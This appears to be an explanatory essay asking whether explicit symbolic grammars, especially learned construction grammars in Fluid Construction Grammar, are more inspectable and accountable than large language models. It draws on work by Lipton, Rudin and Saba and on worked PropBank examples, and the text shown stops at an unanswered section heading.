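# Are explicit symbolic grammars more inspectable and accountable than large language models?

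## What is a symbolic grammar, and how does it differ from a large language model?

A symbolic grammar describes a language in discrete, explicitly written units, such as rules and word entries, that a program applies to analyse or produce sentences. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. It stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers. Some linguists and AI researchers argue that outsiders can check a symbolic grammar in ways they cannot check an LLM, because a person can read and understand a rule but learns almost nothing from reading one of those numbers.

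Symbolic methods dominated language processing from about 1965 to the early 1990s, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). LUNAR, a program from this period, answered questions about the Apollo 11 moon rocks for NASA by parsing each question with rules. Such programs took a great deal of labour to write (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*), and they often failed when people phrased things in unexpected ways. Statistical methods and then neural networks replaced symbolic methods.

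### A grammar of six rules

A very small grammar appears in NLTK's *Building Feature Based Grammars*, a chapter from the handbook of a Python toolkit for language processing:

```
S    →  NP VP
NP   →  Det N
VP   →  V
Det  →  this
N    →  dog
V    →  runs
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, Det for determiner (words such as "this" and "the"), N for noun and V for verb. The arrow means that a program may replace the symbol on the left with whatever stands on the right. Starting from S and applying one rule at a time gives:

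S ⇒ NP VP ⇒ Det N VP ⇒ this N VP ⇒ this dog VP ⇒ this dog V ⇒ this dog runs

This chain is a derivation, the recorded sequence of rule applications that leads from an input to an output. Linguists usually draw it as a tree, with S at the top and the words at the bottom. Every step uses one identifiable rule, so a reader who doubts the result can check each step and find the one they disagree with. The grammar produces only this sentence.

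The same rules form a graph with nine nodes, one for each of the six symbols and three words. An arrow runs from each left-hand symbol to every item on the right of its rule: from S to NP and VP, from NP to Det and N, from VP to V, and from each word class to its word. An arrow means that the item it points to can be a direct part of the item it starts from. A noun phrase can contain a determiner because an arrow runs from NP to Det, but no arrow runs from VP to Det, so a determiner cannot be a direct part of a verb phrase.

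To include everything in the list, the graph also needs labels for order (Det before N) and, when a symbol has several rules, marks that show which arrows belong to the same rule. For example, if someone adds the rule VP → V NP for sentences with an object, a program could not tell without these marks whether a noun phrase alone might count as a verb phrase. With both the labels and the marks, the graph and the list contain the same information, and neither is inherently more readable.

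### Features, unification and constructions

If we add "these", "dogs" and "run" to the word lists so that the grammar also covers a second sentence, "these dogs run", the rules produce eight strings, of which only that sentence and "this dog runs" are grammatical. One fix is to write a singular and a plural copy of every rule, which turns six rules into twelve. According to NLTK, the grammar grows to six times its original size if it also has to distinguish "I", "you" and "she".

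Linguists avoid this by giving the symbols some internal structure. A feature structure is a set of features with values, for instance [category: noun, number: singular]. One rule then covers both sentences:

S → NP[NUM=?n] VP[NUM=?n]

Here ?n is a variable, and the rule requires the noun phrase and the verb phrase to have the same value for number, singular or plural. Programs enforce such requirements by unification, which merges two feature structures and fails if they have conflicting values for the same feature. In NLTK's example, a structure with a house number and a street unifies with one that has only a city, giving an address with all three. "These" is plural and "dog" is singular, so their number values do not unify and "these dog" gets no analysis. "The" has no value for number, so it can go with either "dog" or "dogs".

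Two places in a feature structure can also share one value. In an NLTK example, the address entries for Kim and Kim's spouse Lee point to the same record, so adding a city to Kim's address also adds it to Lee's. The variable ?n links the subject's number to the verb's in the same way.

The Cognitive Science Society's *Symbolic linguistics in the age of generative AI* describes linguists' rules as generally taking the form "combine unit A with unit B if some conditions are met", where each unit has both a form and a meaning. The toy grammar leaves out meaning, but construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, starts from it. A construction is a stored pairing of a form with a meaning or function, and it can be anything from a single word to an abstract sentence pattern. Beuls and Van Eecke's *Construction Grammar and Artificial Intelligence* analyzes the sentence "The more you think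 about it, the less it makes sense". One construction pairs the word "more" with its meaning, and another pairs the frame "the …, the …" with the meaning that one degree varies with another. Construction grammar does not separate the dictionary from the rules, and a program can use the same constructions to get from an utterance to its meaning or from a meaning to an utterance.

Larger grammars of this type need a record of which constructions go together. Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, keep that record as a grammar network, built in a software framework called Fluid Construction Grammar. From the sentence "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories", their program creates three constructions. The first identifies "tell" as a verb. The second recognises the sentence pattern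 and assigns the roles of speaker, hearer and thing told, without mentioning "tell". The third attaches the sense "pass along information". The program links each construction to the other two, which allows them to be used together in one analysis. It can then analyse a new sentence, "First, Moses told the people every command in the law". If another verb later appears in the same pattern, the program adds a link to the existing pattern instead of creating a duplicate. It also counts how often each construction and each link has occurred.

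### How a large language model stores what it knows

An LLM contains no such inventory. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, the program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

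The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. *You Shall Know a Construction by the Company it Keeps* (Verheyen, Doumen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these vectors with symbols. Two symbols either match or differ, so the symbol DOG is no closer to PUPPY than to PHILOLOGY, whereas the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "puppy". The network passes the vectors through many layers, multiplying them in each layer by weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so a prediction about a verb can draw on a subject several words back.

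Before training, the model predicts no better than chance. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and no one writes any rules during the process. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

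When a competent LLM continues "this dog", it gives "runs" a higher probability than "run", just as if it contained the rule with ?n. But an inspector who opens the file of weights might find the value 0.031 at some position. That number multiplies one entry of one vector in one layer, whether the text is about dogs or tax law. Its effect depends on the input and on thousands of neighbouring weights, so the inspector can't infer anything about singular subjects from it.

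In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched pythia-1b, a small LLM, for the components that make it continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They traced most of the effect to one attention head and 18 neurons, units that each compute a single number from many inputs. When they overwrote these components with average values, the model's preference for the correct verb shrank by 78 percent. The components are a small part of the network, but each neuron takes in 2,048 numbers, so the 18 have nearly 37,000 incoming weights between them, and Yao and colleagues do not regard the set as the complete mechanism. In the NLTK grammar, subject-verb agreement is written in one line, and anyone can remove it by deleting the variable from that line.

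However, a grammar that relies on exact matching can fail on words missing from its training text. Verheyen and colleagues worked with a grammar of 21,052 constructions that could not find the event in "it enraged me" because the verb "enrage" had never occurred in that text. The grammar had constructions for "anger", "madden" and "infuriate", but it could not apply them because none of these verbs is the same symbol as "enrage". After the researchers replaced the word symbols with vectors, the program matched "enrage" to "infuriate" and found the event. A single system can therefore combine readable constructions with unreadable numbers, so the two designs are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

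### Different jobs, different origins

The two kinds of system also perform different tasks. A grammar typically maps a sentence to a structure or a meaning, or a meaning back to a sentence. Given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", it can at best work out that "who" stands for the unknown subject of "wrote". An LLM produces "Charles Darwin" because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. The same training also lets it summarise, translate and hold a conversation.

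Jurafsky and Martin's textbook lists things a model could learn by guessing missing words: that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and that a professor is a "he". The model learns grammar, arithmetic, literary history and prejudice by the same procedure and stores them in the same weights. A symbolic grammar covers only the language part, and other software handles the rest. In early language processing, parsing was a crucial step towards extracting meaning from text. Today, according to the textbook, researchers use linguistic structure mainly to study LLMs and to answer questions in linguistics and the social sciences. A grammar is therefore one component of a system, while an LLM is much closer to a whole system. If a grammar seems easier to read, part of the reason may be its narrower scope.

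A grammar network is also easy to confuse with a knowledge graph, which stores facts about the world. In a knowledge graph, a link labelled "wrote" might run from Virginia Woolf to *A Room of One's Own*, whereas in a grammar network, a link from the verb "tell" to a sentence pattern means that the two are compatible. A reader can't tell them apart by data format alone, since feature structures can record whether a noun is singular or plural or, in another of NLTK's examples, Lee's telephone number.

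Linguists write some grammars by hand, rule by rule, as with the toy grammar or the far larger English Resource Grammar. Programs extract others from a treebank, a collection of sentences stored with their checked grammatical analyses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* that the program records the rule VP → MD VP wherever an analysis has a verb phrase made up of a modal verb and another verb phrase, as in "should arrive". The Penn Treebank yields about 4,500 different rules for verb phrases alone. It has separate rules for a verb followed by one, two, three or four prepositional phrases, where a linguist could cover any number of them with two rules. Each extracted rule is as easy to read as a line of the toy grammar, but it records what occurred in the data, so there may be no human reason behind it.

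The network grammar of Van Eecke and Beuls is also learned, and it has tens of thousands of constructions. In the larger of its two sources, annotators had marked 390,266 events and their participants across 137,812 utterances. A program derived the grammar from data, as with an LLM, but the two differ in what the program ultimately stores and in how much human annotation it needs beforehand.

### Inspectable, interpretable, auditable, accountable

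People who praise symbolic grammars often use these four words interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a benefits office uses a learned construction grammar to extract who paid whom from applicants' letters. The contractor that supplied the grammar promises correct results for 95 percent of letters. One applicant writes "My brother lent me the rent", and the program records the applicant as the lender.

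- **Inspectable** means that a person can look up individual pieces of what the system knows and read them. A caseworker opens the grammar and finds the entry for "lend", its links and their frequencies.
- **Interpretable** means that a person who reads the pieces can understand what they do and how they produce the behaviour. The caseworker can read the entry and still have no idea why it led to this mistake, or whether "My brother lent me his car" would go wrong too.
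- **Auditable** means that an outsider can check specific claims about the system's behaviour against evidence. The contractor's engineers may understand every construction, but if they release neither the program nor its results, nobody else can test the 95 percent. The test itself requires no look inside: an auditor could run a sample of letters through an LLM and count its errors in the same way.
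- **Accountable** applies to people and organisations, and means that they must explain and justify the system's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Suppose an auditor does run the test and finds 80 percent. If the applicant has nowhere to appeal and the contractor loses nothing, the system has passed through an audit and no one is accountable for it.

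## What exactly is the argument that symbolic grammars are easier to audit?

Linguists who build construction grammars say that people can read and understand them, and the AI researcher Walid Saba says that nobody can do the same with an LLM. The argument needs both claims, plus an explanation of how readability leads to accountability, which neither the linguists nor Saba spell out.

Beuls and Van Eecke write that the main advantage of using a construction grammar in the Penelope opinion facilitator, a tool for readers of online news, is that it is "entirely transparent and human-interpretable". When a user types in "Global warming causes floods", the grammar detects a causal frame, a type of situation with named roles, and makes "global warming" the cause and "floods" the effect. If the user clicks on the cause, the tool lists articles that name the same cause. Beuls and Van Eecke consider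 the grammar transparent because every frame and role comes from applying a construction.

Beuls and Van Eecke say something similar about grammars that artificial agents learn in question-and-answer games. An agent generalises from "What is the color of the car?" and "What is the color of the sheep?" to a question pattern with an open slot. They call the learning process and the resulting grammars fully explainable, which they think suits the current interest in "explainable and trustworthy AI". These are passing remarks, and the chapter reports no test of how well people understand the grammars.

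Saba makes much stronger claims. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) argues that any knowledge of language in an LLM lies in billions of weights, "none of which is meaningful on its own", and that explainability "can never be attained" in such models. *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023) calls LLMs "hopelessly unexplainable" and attributes this to their architecture, so changing the network's size would make no difference.

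The argument rests on the idea that explaining a result means running the computation backwards. *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (2023) says this can be done if the output determines the inputs, or if the program has saved a symbolic record of the steps, such as a syntax tree. By contrast, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce a neuron's output of 0.87.

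But the steps of ordinary arithmetic can't be recovered from the result alone either, since 12 can come from 3 × 4 or from 5 + 7. They can be recovered only from a saved record, and a program that runs an LLM can also save every input, weight and intermediate value. Saba's own tree for 0.87 has two inputs and two weights as its leaves. The saved steps of an LLM are complete but mean nothing to a reader, so Saba's case rests on the claim about individual weights.

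Saba wants to replace LLMs with symbolic language models, which would also learn from how people use words but store the results in readable entries. In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), the entry for "book" lists properties such as popular (0.9) and educational (0.8), and activities such as reading (0.9) and writing (0.8). Saba gets these by asking an LLM to fill the gap in sentences like "Everyone likes to read a … book". Anyone can read the entry, but it doesn't show why "popular" scores 0.9 rather than 0.8, and the number comes from an LLM, a kind of model the same paper calls "utterly unexplainable".

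### The six premises

The combined argument runs as follows:

1. A symbolic grammar stores its knowledge in discrete units, each of which means something.
2. Every output follows from applications of those units, and the program records them.
3. A person can find a faulty unit and change it locally, without disturbing the rest.
4. LLMs lack all three properties.
5. Systems with these properties are more inspectable than systems without them.
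6. Inspectability makes a system's makers and users more accountable.

If all six premises hold, the people behind a grammar are more accountable than the people behind an LLM. Premises 1 and 2 come from Beuls and Van Eecke, and premise 4 comes from Saba. Premise 3 extends the first two. If one construction caused a wrong analysis, correcting that construction should fix the analysis. The premises can fail separately. If LLMs turn out to have readable parts, grammars are still just as readable, but the argument no longer gives a reason to prefer them.

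### Which kind of transparency each premise needs

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The six-rule grammar for "this dog runs" easily meets this standard. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model will provably settle on a single solution, but Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

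Premise 1 requires decomposability, which is hard to achieve even in simple models because the meaning of one part can depend on the others. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age and weak immunity. The scores in a construction grammar could shift similarly when someone adds a competing construction.

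Premise 2 needs only a limited form of simulatability. As Lipton points out, a decision tree can be enormous while the path to any one answer stays short. When Beuls and Van Eecke's program analyses "The more you think about it, the less it makes sense", eleven constructions lead to the solution, and a patient reader can follow them however large the grammar is. However, the program also tried other combinations, and the solution is number 41 among its intermediate states. Such programs can choose what to try next using scores based on past success, or even a neural network. If premise 2 also covers that choice, the eleven steps are not a full record of how the program reached its analysis.

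Local repair, premise 3, requires more than decomposability. If the grammar is decomposable, a person can find a faulty unit, but to change it safely they must also know what it does in all other sentences. They would have to simulate the whole grammar, or at least test it widely. In the remark about weights that supports premise 4, Saba denies that LLMs are decomposable at the level of single weights, but leaves open whether larger parts of the network have an intelligible function.

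None of the premises depends on algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, although Beuls and Van Eecke come close to claiming it when they call the learning process explainable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) later apply "algorithmic transparency" instead to the procedure that leads from input to output, which is nearly premise 2. Two people can therefore agree that a grammar is "algorithmically transparent" but mean different properties.

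Lipton also argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Van Eecke and Beuls's network grammar has tens of thousands of constructions, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. LLMs are not compact either, so Lipton's point doesn't favour them, but it does mean that writing knowledge down as rules is not enough to establish premise 5.

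### Rudin's case for readable models

Much of the support for premise 5 comes from a dispute about machine learning in courts and hospitals. The dispute is over whether engineers should restrict a model to a form that people can read, or train whatever works best and explain it afterwards, usually with a second model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models whenever the stakes are high.

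The central argument is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that produces nearly the same outputs may reach them in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But a model that used race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS relied on other factors that correlate with race, such as age.

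Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that consists of only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

The dilemma favours grammars over LLMs. When a user asks an LLM why it analysed a sentence in a certain way, it generates more text, which may not describe the computation behind the analysis. A grammar's derivation consists of steps that the program actually took. The rest of Rudin's case is harder to apply to grammars. The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as other models comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, and Rudin concedes that interpretability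 is much harder to define for images. Raw text is more like images than a table of arrests. Size is another difficulty, since Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once. But Rudin also allows for large logical models in which each explanation stays small, and a derivation of eleven constructions might be small enough.

Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues again that accuracy and simplicity do not generally conflict, because many different models tend to fit the same data about equally well. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations produced after a model has given its output. It cites an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions in X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the image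 regions that had influenced it. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Auditors also want to make such predictions, so an explanation that is wrong in its details may still help them.

The dilemma also overlooks explanations that cover only part of a model. Yao and colleagues' account of how a small LLM makes verbs agree with their subjects could be correct without being equal to the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third option beside readable design and imitation. This research tries to identify the computations a network actually performs, rather than find an explanation that merely matches its outputs.

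Some researchers have applied the idea of readable design to neural networks, which complicates premise 4. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, which restricts engineers to simple models, from a moderate one, which adds readable components to deep learning. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible in medicine and is more hopeful about the moderate one.

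Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, follows the moderate approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes training it to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts, using a library of more than 33,000 named ones. A reader can see how much each concept added to a word's score. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and the network that decides which concepts apply still consists of ordinary weights.

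### From "can be read" to "someone answers for it"

If "inspectable" only means that people can look up the pieces and read them, premise 5 is trivial, because it repeats premise 1. Supporters of grammars usually mean more than that. According to Beuls and Van Eecke, detecting a frame always results from applying a construction and is "thereby linguistically motivated and explainable". This inference skips a step, because a reader may know which construction applied, like the caseworker who found the entry for "lend", but not why it was chosen over others that also fitted.

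Accountability requires more than understanding. Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Experts designed it, and it is a black box only because it is a trade secret. A system can therefore have an interpretable design that defendants are not allowed to see. If a typing error in one of COMPAS's 130 factors leads to a longer prison sentence, the prisoner may suffer for years while the company loses nothing. Publishing the model would help the defendant spot the error, but it would not oblige anyone to correct it.

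Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A company that sold a black box anyway would be held accountable. Lipton adds that an explanation helps people contest a decision that affects them only if it makes falsifiable claims and someone will change the decision when those claims prove false.

Many explanations often fit the same decision, so a company can also choose the one that suits it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers this problem where a company's interests conflict with those of the people it makes decisions about. The paper concludes that testing the decisions directly, as an auditor could with the applicants' letters, is usually more useful than testing the explanations.

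### What would count as evidence

Premises 4 and 5 compare two kinds of system, so a fair test of either has to give both the same task.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Units mean something | Trained readers see single units and agree, correctly, on what each one does | Readers cannot tell what a unit does without the rest of the grammar, or its effect depends on an unexplained number |
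| 2. Outputs follow from recorded applications | An outsider reruns the recorded steps and gets the same output every time | A statistical model chooses between several valid derivations, and the record omits its reasons |
| 3. Local repair | In a working grammar, maintainers fix one error and other analyses stay correct | Fixes regularly break other sentences, or an error has no single unit behind it |
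| 4. LLMs lack all three | Researchers search LLMs and find no parts with a stable meaning, no intelligible steps and no edits without side effects | Researchers find such parts, trace outputs through them and change one behaviour without disturbing others |
| 5. More inspectable | People who study a grammar predict its errors better than people who study an LLM with the best available tools | Both groups do equally well, or do no better than people who only see inputs and outputs |
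| 6. More accountable | Someone reads a system's rules and, as a result, wins a correction or a penalty that outside testing would not have secured | Nobody answers for the errors of readable systems, or the makers of opaque systems answer for theirs just as often |

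## What can an inspector read in a working symbolic grammar?

The English grammar of Van Eecke and Beuls is the best evidence that people can read a symbolic grammar of realistic size. It has 40,688 constructions, and its task is to find the events in a sentence and work out who did what to whom. It works on news reports, emails and telephone conversations, not just on sentences a linguist chose to suit it.

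The grammar runs in Fluid Construction Grammar (FCG), an open-source framework that researchers have used since the early 2000s, mostly to simulate how groups of artificial agents develop a shared language.

### From annotated text to 40,688 constructions

The two annotated collections that Van Eecke and Beuls used follow a scheme called PropBank. Its basic unit is the roleset, which describes one sense of a verb (or of another word for an event) and numbers the participants. PropBank's *Predicate* page for "tell" gives two rolesets for the plain verb. The first, tell.01, means "pass along information", with the speaker as Arg0, the utterance as Arg1 and the hearer as Arg2. The second, tell.02, means "distinguish, determine", as in "his team couldn't tell whether accounts receivable had been paid".

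The role numbers don't mean the same thing for every verb. Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues explain in *PropBank Comes of Age* (2022) that PropBank defines roles separately for each sense of a verb because linguists had long thought it too difficult to draw up one list for a whole language. Arg0 is usually whoever acts and Arg1 is usually whatever the action affects, but Arg2 is the hearer in tell.01 and the destination in put.01.

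Van Eecke and Beuls count 154,391 utterances and 440,528 roleset instances in the two collections (their figures for the separate collections add up to 300 more). An instance is one use of an event word with its participants. The learning program goes through the text once and keeps only the numbered roles. For example, annotators marked "still" as a time expression in "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories", so the program ignores it.

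The resulting grammar has three types of construction:

| Type | Number | Example | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-evoking | 9,800 | tell(verb) | A word that can express an event |
| Argument structure | 22,568 | arg0(np)-v(v)-arg2(np)-arg1(np) | A sentence pattern and the role of each phrase in it |
| Roleset | 8,320 | tell.01 | A sense, which fits certain words in certain patterns |

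The grammar's usage counts show that about 68,000 annotated instances, or 15 percent, added nothing to the grammar. Each instance that the program learned from added one to the count for each type of construction, and the counts for each type total only 372,527. Van Eecke and Beuls do not discuss this shortfall, but they say that the method fails when the parser divides a sentence into different phrases from those the annotators marked, which probably explains part of it.

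### One sentence, three constructions

Van Eecke and Beuls demonstrate the grammar on "First, Moses told the people every command in the law". A separate neural parser first divides the sentence into nested phrases. FCG stores these in a transient structure, a record of everything the program has established about the sentence so far. Beuls and Van Eecke explain that every construction has a set of conditions and a set of additions. If the record meets the conditions, the program copies the record and puts the additions into the copy.

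The three constructions learned from the sentence about Old Li Jingtang apply here, in the following order:

| Construction | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| tell(verb) | A verb whose dictionary form is "tell" | The category tell(verb), and an empty slot for the sense |
| arg0(np)-v(v)-arg2(np)-arg1(np) | A subject noun phrase, and two noun phrases in the same verb phrase as the verb; a link between this pattern and the verb's category | A category for the pattern, and the roles: "Moses" is Arg0, "the people" is Arg2, "every command in the law" is Arg1 |
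| tell.01 | Links from tell.01 to both of the categories already added | The sense tell.01, in the empty slot |

The tell(verb) construction does not specify the sense of "tell", because the word has a different sense in "I could not tell them apart". Only the combination of word and pattern determines the sense.

The pattern identifies each phrase by its route from the verb through the tree of phrases. To reach the subject, the program goes up to the verb phrase, up again to the sentence, and down to a noun phrase. The two objects have identical routes because both sit directly in the verb phrase, so the learning program added a condition that the hearer comes before the thing told. It adds such word-order conditions only where it would otherwise confuse two phrases.

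The pattern doesn't mention "tell", so only the links keep it from applying to every verb followed by two noun phrases. Without its link to tell(verb), the pattern could not apply to "told", even if the phrases fitted.

Verheyen and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in their smaller grammar of 21,052 constructions, which found no searching event in "Try googling it for more info". By reading the grammar, the researchers could see that it had a construction for the verb "google" and a pattern for commands with an object, but no link between them. A tester who saw only the output would know that the program had missed the event, but could only guess whether it lacked the verb, the pattern or something else.

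All the links are present for the sentence about Moses. The program reports an event of passing along information, with "Moses" as the speaker, "the people" as the hearer and "every command in the law" as the utterance. "First" gets no role because the grammar contains only numbered roles.

### Replaying and editing

*PyFCG* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2025) presents a library that makes FCG available in Python. A user can load a grammar, list its constructions by name, add or delete them, and watch in a web browser as each one applies. Anyone with the grammar file and the same parser can therefore repeat an analysis and look at every intermediate record.

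The trace is most useful when the result looks wrong. In the notebook of worked examples accompanying the 2026 grammar, Van Eecke and Beuls enter "Margaret Thatcher was elected Prime Minister of Britain". The program correctly finds an election with Thatcher as the candidate. It also reports a second event, a state of being in which Thatcher is "elected Prime Minister of Britain", as though "was" were the main verb. The trace would show which constructions built this extra event.

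But an inspector may draw the wrong conclusions by reading a different version of the grammar from the one an organisation uses. Van Eecke and Beuls also report that, with the grammar of 21,052 constructions, the program finds only the election in this sentence. They have released three further versions of the new grammar: one learned from every usable instance, one that leaves out events with no participants, and one without the constructions that occurred only once.

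The *PyFCG* paper also demonstrates editing on a small scale, using a hand-written grammar of six constructions that covers "Firefighters cut the child free". Van Eecke and Beuls add a construction for "dog" and a link that allows it to serve as the noun in a noun phrase. When they then give the program the meaning of a sentence about a dog, it produces "Firefighters cut the dog free". Nothing else in the grammar had to change, although there is little that an edit could break in a grammar of six constructions.

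### Querying the network

A user can also put questions to the grammar without giving it a sentence. For instance, linguists have long studied the double object pattern, in which two noun phrases follow the verb, as in "give the dog a bone". One command in the notebook retrieves every roleset that occurred in this pattern, with its count. There are 44 of them:

- give.01 occurs 650 times, more than all the others combined.
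- tell.01 occurs 128 times, show.01 62 times and send.01 51 times.
- Nine rolesets occur once, including those for "sing" and "win".

"Explain" is not on the list, which agrees with what linguists say about English: people explain something to someone but rarely "explain someone something". But the grammar does include the verb. When Van Eecke and Beuls enter "Explain this to me again", the program correctly identifies "this" as the thing explained and "to me" as the recipient.

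The same kind of query separates the two senses of "tell". In the notebook, tell.01 occurs about 1,700 times in roughly 150 patterns. The most frequent pattern, with 323 uses, covers sentences such as "She told me that it was raining". Tell.02 occurs only 45 times and never with a double object. In more than half of its uses, the thing determined is a clause, as in "couldn't tell whether…". Van Eecke and Beuls suggest that the idea of transfer in tell.01 may come from the double object pattern and not from the verb. The counts give this only modest support, because the double object accounts for about one in thirteen uses of tell.01, and at that rate one would expect only three or four cases among the 45 uses of tell.02.

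One entry for tell.02 looks out of place. It records a single use of a pattern made up of a question word, a word like "this", the verb and a noun phrase, in that order. PropBank gives a matching example under tell.02: "What does this tell us about the transformation of Taiwan's townships?" Here "tell" surely means passing along information, and PropBank's own page lists the very similar "What this tells us" under tell.01. The annotators probably chose the wrong sense, and the grammar learned their mistake. An inspector can readily notice the entry in a list of 14 patterns, while a tester who tried sentences one by one could easily miss it.

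The inspector needs the original sentences to check such a suspicion fully. Licences prevent Van Eecke and Beuls from distributing the large training collections, so readers have to get them from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers.

The network can also show which verbs behave alike. The program compares how often two verbs combine with each pattern and calculates a score, which is 1 if their links have identical proportions. In the notebook, the verb closest to "tell" is "ask" (0.63), followed by "remind" (0.38) and "teach" (0.37). "Swim" and "consist" are among the most distant. Nobody wrote into the grammar that "tell" resembles "ask", but a reader can trace the score to individual links and counts.

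### What a missing entry proves

An auditor can find out whether the grammar could ever analyse "explain" in the same way as "give" by checking a finite list of links. The program can combine a roleset with the double object pattern only if the two are linked, and explain.01 has no such link. The list, which has no equivalent in an LLM, settles the question for every sentence, including those nobody has thought of. Testing sentences such as "She explained me the rules" could not settle it, because there is no end to the sentences one could try, and the next might succeed even if all the others had failed.

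However, the list of 44 covers only sentences with a noun phrase as subject, so the conclusion is limited to those. A command such as "Tell me a story" has no subject and comes under a separate pattern, in which tell.01 occurs 24 times. "Explain me this" is also a command, so the missing entry does not rule it out. A careful auditor would retrieve all the patterns for explain.01, as Van Eecke and Beuls did for "tell", and look for anything equivalent to a double object. This takes more work than checking one list, but it is still a finite task.

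The labels can also mislead. "Promise" and "offer" are missing from the list of 44 too, yet both take double objects in ordinary English. The University of Colorado's dictionary page *promise-v; 2 Senses* gives the example "He promised me one of his kittens". The two verbs are missing because their roles are numbered differently. The query matches Arg2 followed by Arg1, which is the order for "give" and "tell". But on PropBank's *Predicate* page for "promise", the person who receives the promise is Arg1 and the promised action is Arg2. In annotated examples from the University of Rochester, the recipient of an offer is Arg3. An inspector who didn't know this could conclude that the grammar has no double objects with "promise", when the query had searched for the wrong numbers. "Explain" does not have this problem, because PropBank numbers its roles like those of "tell".

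The proof also depends on the program using only its stored links. Verheyen and colleagues fixed the failure on "googling" by dropping that restriction. "Google" and "disregard" had similar links, and "disregard" was also linked to the pattern for commands. The extended program therefore inferred the same link for "google" while analysing the sentence, and found the right event. This change makes the grammar more useful, but an auditor can no longer conclude from a missing link that a combination is impossible, and would also have to work out which links the program might infer.

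Even in the original program, a missing link rules out only one analysis. Given "She explained me the rules", the program cannot use the double object pattern, but it may still apply the single object pattern and report that "me" is the thing explained. The auditor has then proved that the program will never reach the right analysis through the double object pattern, but not that it will detect the problem and give no answer.

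A gap in the grammar also does not show that something is impossible in English. The verb may not have occurred in the training text, as with "enrage" in the smaller grammar, or it may have occurred only among the 15 percent of instances that left no trace. To judge what the absence of "explain" means for English, a linguist would also need to know how often the verb occurs in other patterns, which the grammar records. The gap is informative if "explain" occurs hundreds of times and never with a double object, but not if it occurs only five times.

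Some gaps in the learned grammar would remain however much text the program processed. PropBank ties every roleset to a word, so annotators cannot mark a meaning that comes from a sentence pattern alone. In "Firefighters cut the child free", the cutting causes the child to become free, but neither "cut" nor "free" means "cause". The hand-written grammar of six constructions has an entry for this pattern and its meaning, but Van Eecke and Beuls acknowledge that their learned grammar of 40,688 constructions cannot capture it.

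## Does the grammar show why one reading was chosen over the others?

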